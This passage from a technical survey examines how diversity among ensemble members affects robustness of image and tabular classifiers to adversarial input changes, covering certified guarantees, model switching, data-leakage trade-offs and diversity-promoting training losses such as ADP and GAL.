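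The condition applies to training examples and guarantees nothing about new ones. It also doesn't depend directly on diversity, so identical classifiers meet it if they are robust, and even very diverse classifiers fail it if a single perturbation fools them all.

### Averaged scores and the angle between gradients

Many ensembles average their members' scores instead of counting votes. For these ensembles, the benefit of diversity is easier to see geometrically. A member's margin is its score for the chosen class minus its score for a rival class. The margin's gradient points in the direction in which the margin rises fastest, and the gradient's length is the rate of that rise. If the scores are linear, the L2 distance to a flip is the margin divided by the gradient's length, as it was for the loan applicant.

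Take m members with equal margins and gradients of equal length G, where every two gradients have the same cosine c. The squared length of a sum of vectors is the sum of all their products with one another. There are m products of a gradient with itself, each G², and m × (m − 1) products of different gradients, each c × G². Averaging divides the total by m², so the averaged gradient has length

G × √((1 + (m − 1) × c) / m).

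The averaged margin equals each member's margin, so the distance to a flip grows by the same factor by which the gradient shrinks.

| Cosine between gradients | Averaged gradient, four members | Distance to a flip, four members | Distance with unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | × 1 | × 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 × G | × 1.26 | × 1.41 |
| 0 | 0.5 × G | × 2 | no limit |

Adding identical members does not increase the distance needed to flip the vote. When the cosine between members is 0.5, four members provide more than half of the largest possible gain. When members are at right angles, the distance grows with the square root of their number, so four members double it and sixteen are needed to double it again.

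These multipliers apply to L2 distance. Under L-infinity, the relevant length of a gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If four members each use a different feature, their gradients are at right angles, but averaging the members leaves the sum and the distance unchanged, as it did for averaged features. The sum falls only if members' gradients have opposite signs on some feature. For example, two members with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also at right angles, but their average is (1, 0), which halves the sum and doubles the L-infinity distance. The angle between gradients alone therefore can't predict how much an ensemble gains against attacks that can change every pixel of an image.

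#### Unequal members

*Hierarchical Pruning of Deep Ensembles with Focal Diversity* (2023) extends the argument to curved functions by dividing the margin by the largest gradient length in the region considered. It proves that the resulting bound for the averaged model is at least as large as the smallest bound among its members. The averaged model's margin is the mean of the members' margins, its largest gradient length is at most the mean of theirs, and a ratio of two means is never below the smallest of the individual ratios.

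This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the member in question may be the worst one. Suppose one member has a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1, so its distance is 1. A second member with the same margin and a parallel gradient of length 4 has a distance of 0.25. Their average has a distance of 0.4, so adding the second model to the first makes the decision easier to flip. If the two gradients were at right angles, the average's distance would rise only to 0.49.

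A majority vote limits the damage that one such member can do. The table below compares voting and averaging for five members with margins of 1 and gradients at right angles. To flip the vote, an attacker has to bring the margins of the three easiest members to zero. The average flips when the mean margin reaches zero, and a steep member can cause most of that drop.

| Members | L2 distance, averaging | L2 distance, majority vote |
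|---|---|---|
| Five with gradient length 1 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| Four with length 1, one with length 10 | 0.49 | 1.42 |

Averaging is better when the members are alike, and voting is better when one of them is much easier to flip. Averaging also depends on the scale of each member's scores. Multiplying all of one member's scores by ten doesn't change its decisions or their robustness, but it would reduce the 2.24 to 1.37, because that member would dominate the average. For this reason, *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) first puts the members on a comparable scale, then chooses weights for them instead of weighting them equally.

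Averaging has another advantage when members are less confident in their mistakes than in their correct answers. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) proves, under assumptions of this kind, that if two members each misclassify a different one of two examples, their average can classify both correctly. For instance, with two classes, if one member gives the true class a probability of 0.8 and the mistaken one gives it 0.4, the average is 0.6, so the ensemble is right. But an attacker can also make the mistaken member more confident. Lowering its 0.4 to 0.1 brings the average down to 0.45, which flips the decision.

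Results on real networks have been mixed. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) describes earlier attempts to blend members' scores as failures. It reports that a majority vote among three models reached 57.32% accuracy under attack, in tests that included new attacks designed for the vote. All three members had already been trained to resist attacks, so the result doesn't show that a vote can replace such training.

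#### Directions that hurt every member

Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, measure diversity by the share of directions that lower every member's score for the right class at once. They assume that each score is roughly linear near the input. One model, or any number of copies of it, then has a share of one half. For two models whose gradients form an angle θ, the share is

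(180° − θ) / 360°,

which gives a third at 60° and a quarter at 90°. For m models with gradients at right angles it is 1/2^m. Adam and Speciel expect independently trained networks to come close to this.

The share of directions that hurt every member can make an ensemble look much safer than it is. With 20 members whose gradients are at right angles, that share is only about one in a million, so random noise would almost never hurt them all. But an attacker can choose to move against the averaged gradient, which hurts every member and flips the ensemble at only √20, or about 4.5, times the distance needed to flip one member. If a change that flips one member is imperceptible, one 4.5 times as large may be too.

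A share of zero would mean that no small step lowers every member's score. By a standard result in linear algebra, this happens exactly when some weighted average of the gradients is zero. With two members, the gradients have to point in opposite directions unless one of them is zero.

Adam and Speciel warn that a lower share doesn't always mean a better ensemble. Three copies of one network trained to resist attack may be more robust than three ordinary networks, even though the copies have a share of a half and the ordinary networks have a share of about an eighth. They also imagine an ensemble with one member per class, each of which always returns its own class. This ensemble is useless, even though its share is zero, because all its gradients are zero, and no attack can fool every member.

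In their tests on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, three-member ensembles with a lower share tended to resist attacks better. But they counted an attack as successful only if all three members gave the same wrong answer, while a majority vote fails when only two do.

### Switching models after an attack

Hsu and colleagues mainly study a different use of diversity, in which only one model makes the decisions at any time. If its owner discovers an attack, the owner can switch to another model from the Rashomon set without retraining. They call this reactive robustness. It depends on transfer, which is how often a change that fools one model also fools another.

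Their basic result limits how much a replacement can gain. Let f₀ be the attacked model and f the replacement. On the attacked inputs,

|error of f − error of f₀| ≤ share of inputs on which f and f₀ disagree.

If f is wrong about an input, then either f₀ is wrong about it too or the two models disagree, so the error of f is at most the error of f₀ plus the share of inputs on which the models disagree. The same argument holds with the models swapped, so their errors differ by at most that share. If an attack has raised the error of f₀ to 70%, a replacement that disagrees with it on 10% of the attacked inputs still has an error of at least 60%.

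Disagreement is necessary but not sufficient for escaping the attack. Suppose an attack fools a two-class model on half of the inputs, and the replacement disagrees with that model on half of them. The replacement makes no errors if it disagrees on exactly the inputs where the attack succeeded, but it gets every input wrong if it disagrees on the other half.

For linear models, Hsu and colleagues give an exact formula. Let w be the replacement's weights and w₀ those of the attacked model, and suppose the attacker moves each input by an L2 distance η in the direction that harms w₀ most. Each of the replacement's margins then falls by

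η × (length of w) × cos(w, w₀).

The formula explains why the rejected loan applicant's L2 counterfactual narrowly failed after the bank retrained. Suppose she lies on her form and claims the counterfactual's figures, which moves her a distance of 7. The cosine between the old rule and the retrained one is 0.99, so the lie moves her 6.93 towards the new boundary, which is 7.07 away. If the bank had switched to a rule based only on savings, with a threshold of 20, the cosine would have been 0.6 and the lie would have moved her only 4.2 towards a boundary 5 away.

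Both replacements reject her, although the savings rule started closer to approving her. Hsu and colleagues prove a general version of this for weights of equal length: once the attack is strong enough, the replacement with the smaller cosine has the lower loss, whatever the two losses were before. Against weaker attacks, the original margins still matter. Moving the boundary without turning it leaves the cosine at 1, so it doesn't reduce transfer.

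The formula applies to an attacker who knows the old model but not the new one. An attacker who knows the whole pool can look for a change that works on all its models. For m linear models with equal margins and gradients at right angles, the shortest such change is √m times as long as the one for a single model, the same factor as for averaging. Hsu and colleagues therefore do not claim that any measure of diversity guarantees robustness against every adaptive attack.

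### How much accurate models can disagree

A replacement has to be accurate on ordinary inputs, and this restricts how diverse the pool can be. Whenever two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If their error rates are e1 and e2, they can therefore disagree on at most

e1 + e2

of ordinary inputs. With two classes, exactly one of them is wrong when they disagree, so they reach the limit only if they are never wrong about the same input.

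Two models with error rates of 5% disagree on at most 10% of ordinary inputs. Suppose an attack raises the first model's error to 70%, and the second is meant to replace it with an error of at most 15% on the attacked inputs. By the bound of Hsu and colleagues, the two models must disagree on at least 55% of those inputs, more than five times the maximum on ordinary ones. Nearly all of the disagreement that protects against such an attack therefore has to occur on unusual inputs.

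This is possible when features that normally go together can be changed separately. Suppose every customer of a bank has savings equal to half their yearly income. One rule approves incomes of at least 36, and another approves savings of at least 18. They agree on every customer, so a test on ordinary data would find no diversity between them. If an applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 15 claims to earn 40, the first rule approves her and the second doesn't.

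Accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee such differences, because it doesn't determine how the models behave on other inputs. Two models may share a weakness there, so researchers have developed training methods meant to reduce transfer.

### Tests on decision trees and networks

Hsu and colleagues tested switching between models using sparse decision trees, which are small enough to read. For each of six datasets, including records of credit risk, repeat offending and bank marketing, they listed all the near-optimal trees of limited size, between about 100,000 and 1.5 million per dataset. They then attacked the best tree with input changes of up to 0.1 in L-infinity distance and measured the other trees' accuracy on the attacked inputs.

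Trees that disagreed more with the attacked tree on ordinary data tended to do better on attacked inputs. The rank correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on all except Adult, which concerns income, and the bank marketing data. On those two, some trees that matched the attacked tree exactly on ordinary inputs still did well on attacked ones. They differed from it only outside the ordinary data, as with the two loan rules, so Hsu and colleagues' measure could not detect the difference. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement on ordinary inputs is only a stand-in for disagreement under attack, which depends on the particular attack.

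Switching trees doesn't make the individual trees any stronger, so the replacement is as vulnerable as its predecessor once an attacker targets it. In another test, Hsu and colleagues attacked each tree separately by changing one binary feature per input. On three datasets, this cut the accuracy of every tree but one by at least 60 percentage points.

Hsu and colleagues also considered an attacker who targets several trees at once. They trained on 100 examples, picked up to ten trees that differed as much as possible, and searched exhaustively for changes that fooled all the trees picked so far. As they added trees, accuracy under this attack rose for the best tree, the worst tree and the average. Attacking only the best tree did more harm to that tree but less to the group than the joint attack did. These results are evidence that few changes fool many different trees. But an attack on a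 vote of nine trees needs to fool only five, and Hsu and colleagues distinguish their search from an attack on an ensemble. The amount of computation the search needs, which limited them to ten trees, is also weak protection, since a better algorithm could reduce it.

Hsu and colleagues tested ten image classifiers that identify animals and share most of their network. The models were 97.3% accurate on unaltered images. An attack on one of them reduced its accuracy to 44.0% and that of the other nine to 61.7% on average. The untargeted models therefore lost 35.6 points, two thirds of the target's loss, perhaps partly because of the shared network. Hsu and colleagues describe this as poor transfer and count the 17.7-point difference between the target and the other models as recovered accuracy, which makes the results sound more encouraging than they are.

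In experiments on small networks trained on tabular data, the model that performed best under attack grew less similar to the original model as the attack became stronger, as the linear theory predicts. To get enough variety, however, the experiments on two of the three datasets allowed models with up to 1.8 times the lowest loss, which is a loose standard for "near-optimal".

### What a diverse pool reveals about its training data

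The models in a diverse pool give different views of the data they were trained on, so anyone who sees many of them can combine the views. Hsu and colleagues prove a bound on how closely the average of m randomly chosen models matches the true probability p of a positive label for a given input. If the whole Rashomon set contains N models whose predictions have mean μ and variance σ², the expected gap is at most

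√((p − μ)² + (N − m) × σ² / ((N − 1) × m)).

The second term shrinks as more models become public. For a large set with a correct mean and a σ of 0.4, the bound falls from 0.4 for one model to about 0.1 for sixteen. A separate theorem shows why diversity matters. Adding a model to a weighted average can bring the average closer to the truth by at most the new model's distance from the averages that were already possible, so a near-copy reveals almost nothing new.

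To test the leak in practice, they trained trees on 100 records and used an existing program to reconstruct the records from up to 200 of the trees. On all six datasets, reconstruction was more accurate from very different trees than from trees similar to the best one. Trees picked at even intervals, from the most similar to the best tree to the least similar, leaked even more than the very different ones.

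The same disagreement that helps a defender can thus help someone who wants the data. Hsu and colleagues measured both effects on groups of evenly spaced trees. Larger groups contained trees that better withstood an attack on the best tree, but they also allowed a more accurate reconstruction. (The robustness figure is that of the best tree in each group under the attack, so it assumes that the defender knows which tree to switch to.)

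The number of trees an organisation could safely release varied widely between datasets. As an illustration, Hsu and colleagues allowed the reconstruction error to fall at most 35% below a baseline. This limit permitted two trees on the data about repeat offending, although robustness kept improving appreciably up to about seven. It permitted 120 on the diabetes data, where robustness improved little after twelve. They suggest keeping a diverse pool in-house and publishing only a few models from it.

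They argue that releasing a Rashomon set need not reveal whether a person's record was in the training data. If two datasets of n records differ in K of them, every model in one dataset's Rashomon set is also in the other's once the other's tolerance is raised by 2K/n. With 50,000 records, replacing one person's record requires an increase of only 0.00004. With the 100 records of the reconstruction test, it requires an increase of 0.02, which doubles the tolerance used there, so the argument offers little reassurance for small datasets.

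## Guarantees computed for trained classifiers

A decision that withstands one attack may still be reversed by a better one. A certificate removes that doubt for a single decision because it is a proved lower bound on the change needed to reverse it. If a loan approval has a certificate of 4 features, the applicant keeps the loan whichever four entries on her form are wrong, and however wrong they are.

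A certificate proves that a decision is stable, but the decision may still be wrong. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an unlimited certificate for every decision, including the wrong ones. Researchers therefore measure certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given size. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes of equal size, the one-label classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% at every certificate size, which is a useful baseline for judging other methods.

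A certificate also covers only one kind of change. A guarantee against changes to any four features doesn't cover small shifts to every feature. A certificate is a lower bound on the change needed to flip a decision, so a small bound doesn't show that a small change would flip it. The proof method may be too coarse to establish a larger bound.

### Members that share no features

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, obtain certificates by dividing up the features. In their method, feature partition aggregation, each feature belongs to exactly one member of the ensemble, so altering it can change at most one vote. As one changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two, the certificate is half the lead, rounded down:

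⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 21 members vote 15 to 6. The lead is 9, or 8 after the tie correction, and the certificate is 4 either way. Four altered features can reduce the vote to 11 to 10 at worst, while a fifth could make it 10 to 11. If 20 members vote 14 to 6, the certificate is 4 if ties go to the winner and 3 if they go to the runner-up.

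The formula is exact if an attacker who alters a feature can control the vote of the member that uses it. Real members often keep their vote when one of their features changes, so the true distance can be larger. The decision can be robust even if no individual member is. Any 11 of the 15 winning members guarantee the decision, and these groups of 11 overlap, so robustness doesn't require separate sufficient reasons.

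The guarantee also covers tampering with the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network in which each sensor supplies one feature. An attacker who controls one sensor can falsify its readings in every training record and in the new input, but this changes only one vote. The training labels must be correct, because every member learns from all of them and a single false label could affect every vote.

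When there are more than two classes, a simple vote ignores information from members that chose neither of the leading classes. Suppose 21 members cast 9 votes for cat, 8 for dog and 4 for fox, with ties going to the class named first. One altered feature could turn a cat vote into a dog vote and change the result, so the certificate is 0. Run-off voting takes the two leading classes and counts which of them each member scores higher. If the four members that voted for fox score cat above dog, cat wins the run-off by 13 to 8. An attacker would have to change three members to reverse that result, or to push cat into third place in the first round, with 6 votes to 8 for dog and 7 for fox. The certificate therefore rises from 0 to 2 without retraining.

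### The comparison with randomized ablation

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with randomized ablation, which uses a single model and makes up to 100,000 copies of each input. Each copy keeps a few randomly chosen features and hides the rest, and the model's most common answer across the copies becomes the prediction. On CIFAR10, the best setting kept 15 of 1,024 pixels. If ten pixels are altered, only about 14% of the copies include any of them, so the alteration can change only that share of the answers. The guarantee is probabilistic because it relies on a random sample of copies, and it doesn't cover tampering with training data.

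The tests used two image datasets, CIFAR10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), and two tabular datasets, Weather and Ames. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 3°C of the true temperature on Weather, or within 15% of a house's sale price on Ames. The median certificate is taken over all test inputs, with wrong predictions ranked below every correct one.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy of one undefended model | Feature partition: median certificate, accuracy | Randomized ablation: median certificate, accuracy |
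|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 1,024 | 95.4% | 13 pixels, 62.4% | 10 pixels, 64.7% |
| MNIST | 784 | 99.6% | 12 pixels, 87.2% | 10 pixels, 93.1% |
| Weather | 128 | 92.6% | 4 features, 76.1% | 1 feature, 75.2% |
| Ames | 352 | 88.1% | 3 features, 65.5% | 1 feature, 67.2% |

Hammoudeh and Lowd write that these larger certificates come with little loss of accuracy, which is broadly true compared with randomized ablation, except on MNIST. With smaller ensembles whose median certificates only matched those of randomized ablation, their method was more accurate on all four datasets (75.0% against 64.7% on CIFAR10, for example). But the ensembles in the table were less accurate than a single undefended model, by 33 percentage points on CIFAR10, 12 on MNIST, 17 on Weather and 23 on Ames.

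Much of the advantage also comes from choices other than the division of features. With simple voting instead of the run-off, the median certificates were 11 pixels on CIFAR10 and 9 on MNIST, and the method did slightly worse than randomized ablation on MNIST. On the two tabular datasets, the members were ensembles of decision trees, while randomized ablation had to use linear models because it hides features, which generally rules out trees. With linear members, the median certificates fell from 4 features to 3 on Weather and from 3 to 2 on Ames, still more than the one feature that randomized ablation could guarantee.

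Feature partition aggregation took about 7 milliseconds to certify each CIFAR10 image, compared with more than 5 seconds for randomized ablation, although training all the members took about ten times as long. Randomized ablation was the leading method of its kind when this comparison appeared at a conference in 2024.

#### How many members to use

Increasing the number of members raises the largest possible lead but leaves each member with fewer features. On CIFAR10, with run-off voting, the median certificate rose and then fell:

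| Members | Pixels per member, about | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205 | 91.8% | 2 |
| 25 | 41 | 78.6% | 8 |
| 55 | 19 | 70.3% | 11 |
| 115 | 9 | 62.4% | 13 |
| 250 | 4 | 53.5% | 5 |

A unanimous vote of five members can be certified against only two altered pixels, however accurate the members are. With 250 members, the certificate could in principle exceed 100 pixels, but each member then uses only four pixels and makes so many mistakes that the winning class typically leads by few votes. With one pixel per member, simple voting was right on 33% of images, and its certified accuracy at 130 altered pixels was 11%, barely above the 10% of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

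The best number of members therefore depends on how many pixels the attack alters. An ensemble of five suits an attack on two pixels and keeps most of the accuracy, but an attack on 50 requires a much larger and less accurate ensemble.

#### Attacks with a known shape

A sticker on a road sign alters a block of neighbouring pixels. Feature partition aggregation allows for any set of altered pixels, so it covers stickers of every shape. With 180 members, it certified 41.6% of CIFAR10 images against any 24 altered pixels. Derandomized smoothing, a method designed for stickers, certified between 0% and 72.7% of images against 24-pixel rectangles, depending on the rectangle's shape. Against a 25-pixel square, it certified 57.7%, compared with 41.0% for feature partition aggregation. Knowing an attack's shape in advance can therefore allow a larger guarantee, but that guarantee may disappear if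 the attacker uses a different shape.

### What members lose when they share no features

Some features are informative only in combination. Suppose an order is fraudulent exactly when its billing and delivery countries differ, and each is drawn independently from the same two equally common countries. A model that uses both features is never wrong. If one ensemble member has the billing country and another has the delivery country, neither can do better than chance, and no vote between them recovers the answer. Any partition of the features loses interactions of this kind, and Hammoudeh and Lowd advise choosing one that loses as few as possible while giving every member about the same amount of information.

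Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a member that has only one small patch of an image learns little about the rest. Hammoudeh and Lowd give each member pixels at regular intervals across the whole image. With 25 members on CIFAR10 and simple voting, this certified 53.0% of images against eight altered pixels, compared with 42.5% for a random partition. But if images are 32 pixels wide and there are 32 members, each member gets a single column. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that such choices severely reduce the certificates, and they left them out of their detailed image results. For tabular data, where the order of the features means nothing, regular intervals had no consistent advantage over random division.

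Members can also share some features, which preserves more of the interactions. An altered feature can then affect several members, which makes the exact certificate NP-hard to calculate in general. In the same CIFAR10 test, sharing features raised the certified proportion from 42.5% to at most 45.8%, well below the 53.0% achieved with regular intervals.

One forged payslip can still change several votes if its figures are spread across several members. Assigning every figure from a document to the same member would make the certificate a count of documents, but it would also make the members less equal, since one document may contain most of the useful information.

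### Decision trees on separate features

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, had earlier divided features among decision trees. To resist an attacker who can alter b features, they split the features at random into 2b + 1 sets and train one tree on each. The attacker can affect at most b trees, so at least b + 1, a majority, are unaffected. They repeat this with new random splits and combine all the trees, and the attacker still cannot affect a majority.

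A majority of untouched trees protects a decision only if enough of them are right. With b = 2, five trees might vote 3 to 2, and altering one feature could then reverse the result. Calzavara and colleagues therefore also calculate a bound for each input. For each feature, they count the correct trees that test it on the path the input takes. They then add the b largest counts to the number of trees that are already wrong. If the total is less than half the number of trees, no change to b features can make the forest wrong.

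They compared their forests with ordinary random forests and with random subspaces, an older method that trains each tree on a random sample of the features (here 20%). The accuracies below come from an exhaustive search for harmful changes, so no stronger attack of the same kind could lower them. The partitioned forests in the table use b = 5.

| Dataset and method | No features altered | One altered | Two altered |
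|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, random forest | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Spam, random subspaces | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| Spam, partitioned features | 86% | 83% | 77% |
| Wine, random forest | 98% | 87% | 15% |
| Wine, random subspaces | 97% | 92% | 71% |
| Wine, partitioned features | 95% | 92% | 79% |

The trees in a random forest differ, but most of them can still test the same few informative features. Random subspaces avoid much of that dependence and account for most of the gain in robustness. Strictly separating the features adds almost nothing when the attacker alters one feature, but 7 or 8 points when the attacker alters two.

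The results also depend on correctly guessing how many features the attacker can alter. On the spam data, a forest built with b = 1 classified only 34% of inputs correctly when the attacker altered two features. Choosing a large b as a precaution works only if the data has enough informative features. Calzavara and colleagues found 15 informative features in a breast cancer dataset, too few to divide well among the eleven sets that b = 5 requires.

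The bound was tight for some forests and useless for others. On the breast cancer data with two altered features, its quick version guaranteed 87.6% accuracy for a forest with b = 3, whose true worst case was 90.0%. For a forest with b = 1, it guaranteed 0%, although the true worst case was 67.0%.

### Members that use every feature

Dividing the features among the members of an ensemble gives no guarantee against small changes to all the features, because such changes reach every member. Certificates against them have to account for how the members respond to the same change.

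The simplest method is to certify each member separately. A majority vote is safe for an input if more than half of the members are correct and certified on it. Jonas and Evans, in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, found this method almost useless for large ensembles. It cannot certify the vote whenever half of the members are vulnerable, even if no single change fools them all at once. When members average their scores, one can instead treat the whole ensemble as a single large network and certify it with an existing method.

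Jonas and Evans combined networks trained to withstand different changes, such as one for changes to even digits and another for changes to odd ones. The even-digit network had certificates for 77.5% of the cases it was trained for but only 38.0% overall. An averaged pair of these specialists had certificates for 78.1% of MNIST digits, compared with 72.7% for a single network trained to withstand all changes. An ensemble of ten reached 85.6%. These figures compare ensembles with a single network, so they don't separate the effect of specialising from the effect of using more networks.

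If an averaged ensemble is certified to favour the right class after every permitted change, then for each wrong class at least one member must score the right class higher, so the members can never all agree on a wrong answer. An ensemble of the same members that answers only when they all agree would therefore never answer wrongly under those changes, though an attacker could still stop it from answering by making them disagree. Even without an attack, Jonas and Evans had to reject 9.7% of inputs to bring the error rate down to almost zero.

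*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* uses the certification method to choose each member's weight. For each member, the method gives a linear lower bound on the margin that holds for every permitted change, and the weighted average of these bounds is a bound for the ensemble. As with averaged gradients, coefficients with opposite signs partly cancel, which improves the bound under L-infinity. With 12 networks on MNIST and changes of up to 0.3, choosing the weights this way only slightly reduced the share of digits without a certificate, from 36% with equal weights to 34%.

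#### Diverse gradients and large margins

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, extend the earlier formula for linear scores, margin divided by gradient length, to curved ones. Let m be the averaged margin, g the length of its gradient, and β a limit on how much the gradient of any class score can change per unit of distance. A decision survives every L2 change smaller than r if, for each rival class,

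g ≤ m / r − β × r,

and it cannot survive them all unless

g ≤ m / r + β × r.

When β is 0, both conditions reduce to the linear formula.

Suppose each of four ensemble members has a margin of 0.6 and a gradient of length 1, with β = 0.1. Under the conditions, the distance to a flip for a single member is between 0.57 and 0.64. If the four gradients are at right angles to one another, their average has length 0.5 and the distance for the ensemble is between 1 and 2, so the guaranteed distance rises from 0.57 to 1.

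In ordinary neural networks, β is so large that the guaranteed distance is close to zero. Yang and colleagues therefore use randomized smoothing, which adds normally distributed noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the answers, the certified L2 distance is σ × z(p), where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives a distance of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16. Because p is estimated from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Yang and colleagues average the members' scores on each noisy copy before counting the answers, so an ensemble has a larger certified distance if averaging produces the right answer on more of the copies.

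Averaging models without changing their training raised certified accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR10, at an L2 distance of 1.5, a single model had a certified accuracy of 21.9% and an average of three ordinary models had 24.2%. Training the three to have different gradients and large margins raised this to 30.3%. At a distance of 2, the same training raised it from 16.0% to 20.3%. Because the training also encouraged large margins, the gain can't be attributed to diversity alone.

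Yang and colleagues note that earlier work on smoothed ensembles, such as *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020), did not account for diversity. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) attributes the benefit of ensembling to averaging out variation in the margin, which enlarges the certified distance. It reports clear gains whether the members were trained with the same method or different ones, so ensembling can bring some improvement without deliberate variety in training.

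### Certified members in an unsafe ensemble

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove that a cascade of certified models can produce a false certificate even when every member's certificate is right. A cascade tries its members in a fixed order and uses the first one that has a certificate for its own answer. If none has, it uses the last member's answer without a certificate.

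A loan rule with one feature shows how a cascade of certified models can issue a false certificate. Suppose a bank wants certificates against errors of up to €1,000 in yearly income. Its first model approves incomes of at least €40,000, and its second approves incomes of at least €35,000. The first model would reject an applicant who earns €39,200, but she is within €1,000 of its boundary, so it can't certify the rejection and the cascade moves to the second model. That model approves her with €4,200 to spare, and the cascade reports a certified approval. If her income were €38,800, the first model would reject her with a valid certificate, and so would the cascade. An error of €400 can therefore reverse a decision that was certified against errors of up to €1,000, because each model's certificate covers only its own answer and not the switch between models.

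Mangal and colleagues designed an attack that exploits such switches and tried it on 15 cascades published by other researchers. In the worst case, on MNIST with L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, the cascade's reported certified accuracy was 65.4%. The attack found a harmful change for 88.9% of the inputs with supposed certificates and reduced the cascade's accuracy to 7.7%. A slower version reduced it to 4.9%. The best single member had a valid certified accuracy of 56.2%.

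In Mangal and colleagues' table, seven of the 15 cascades did worse under attack than the certified accuracy of their best member. All seven were on MNIST, and none of the seven cascades on CIFAR10 did worse. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's statement that this almost always happened. Every cascade still gave some false certificates, though in some cases for only about 3% of the certified inputs.

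They also give a voting rule with sound certificates. The vote is certified if the certified votes for the winning class outnumber all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. Only uncertified members can change their answers, so the winning class would still win if they all switched to the strongest rival.

The gain from such a vote depends on which inputs each member is robust on. Suppose three members are each right, with a certificate, on 50 of 100 inputs. In an example that Mangal and colleagues construct, exactly two members are certified on each of 75 inputs, so the vote has certificates for 75. If all three are certified on the same 50 inputs, the vote has certificates for only those 50. If they share 25 certified inputs and each has another 25 of its own, they cover all 100 inputs between them, but the vote may have certificates for only the 25 they share. Members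 therefore have to differ enough that some are certified where others are not, and overlap enough to form certified majorities. In their first experiments, Mangal and colleagues found that balance difficult to achieve on realistic data.

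## Attack experiments on ensembles trained to differ

In an attack experiment, researchers alter a classifier's test images and report its robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly. This figure is an upper bound, unlike certified accuracy, because a better attack may lower it.

Between 2019 and 2021, four research groups trained the members of an ensemble to differ, hoping that an input change that fools one member would not fool the others. Each group changed the loss, the number that training minimizes. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the true class.

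All four groups tested ensembles of ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR10 and averaged the members' outputs. They measured attack strength as L-infinity distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A strength of 0.03, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, is standard for CIFAR10. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot see the ensemble and creates the altered images using a substitute model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the ensemble's parameters.

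### ADP: different second choices

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted members to differ without becoming less accurate. Accurate members must agree on the right class, so only the probabilities they give to the wrong classes can differ. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), treats each member's probabilities for the wrong classes as a vector and scales it to length 1. The ensemble's diversity on an image is the squared volume that these vectors span, which is 1 if they are all at right angles to each other and 0 if any two are the same.

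Suppose two members classify a picture of a cat, and each gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. If the first gives 0.2 to "dog" and 0.1 to "fox", and the second does the reverse, the cosine between their vectors of dog and fox probabilities is 0.8, and the diversity is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the first gives the remaining 0.3 to "dog" and the second gives it to "fox", the diversity is 1. The ensemble's probability for "cat" is the same in both cases.

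The full loss for an image is

sum of the members' cross-entropies − α × H − β × log(diversity),

where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which grows as the prediction spreads over more classes. The entropy term has to be there. Pang and colleagues prove that without it, the best solution is for every member to give the true class a probability of 1, which leaves no second choices to diversify. With both terms, three members and ten classes, the ideal solution gives each member three wrong classes of its own.

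On CIFAR-10, ADP reduced a three-member ensemble's error on unaltered images from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each member became less accurate. Robust accuracy against a white-box attack of strength 0.02 rose from 6.6% to 30.4%. On MNIST, at a strength of 0.15, it rose from 6.3% to 41.0%. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where robust accuracy rose from 11.7% to 18.3% at a strength of 0.01.

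The entropy term alone achieved most of the gain on CIFAR10, with a robust accuracy of 26.8%. Pang and colleagues note that the entropy term by itself also makes the members' second choices more varied, so the comparison doesn't rule out a role for diversity.

A more basic worry is that the loss depends on the predictions for the training images, not on how quickly those predictions change nearby. Suppose a small alteration to an image of a cat makes each of three members give a probability of 0.1 to "cat" and 0.9 to a different wrong class. The average gives 0.1 to "cat" and 0.3 to each of the three wrong classes, so the ensemble is wrong even though its members' predictions for the wrong classes are as diverse as the measure allows.

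### GAL: different gradient directions

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked on the changes themselves. A small change harms a member most along the gradient of its loss, so they trained the members to have gradients in different directions. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(g_a, g_b)),

where g_a and g_b are the loss gradients of two members and the sum runs over all pairs. The formula is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine among the pairs, so it puts the most pressure on the two most similar members. Training minimises the average cross-entropy plus half of GAL.

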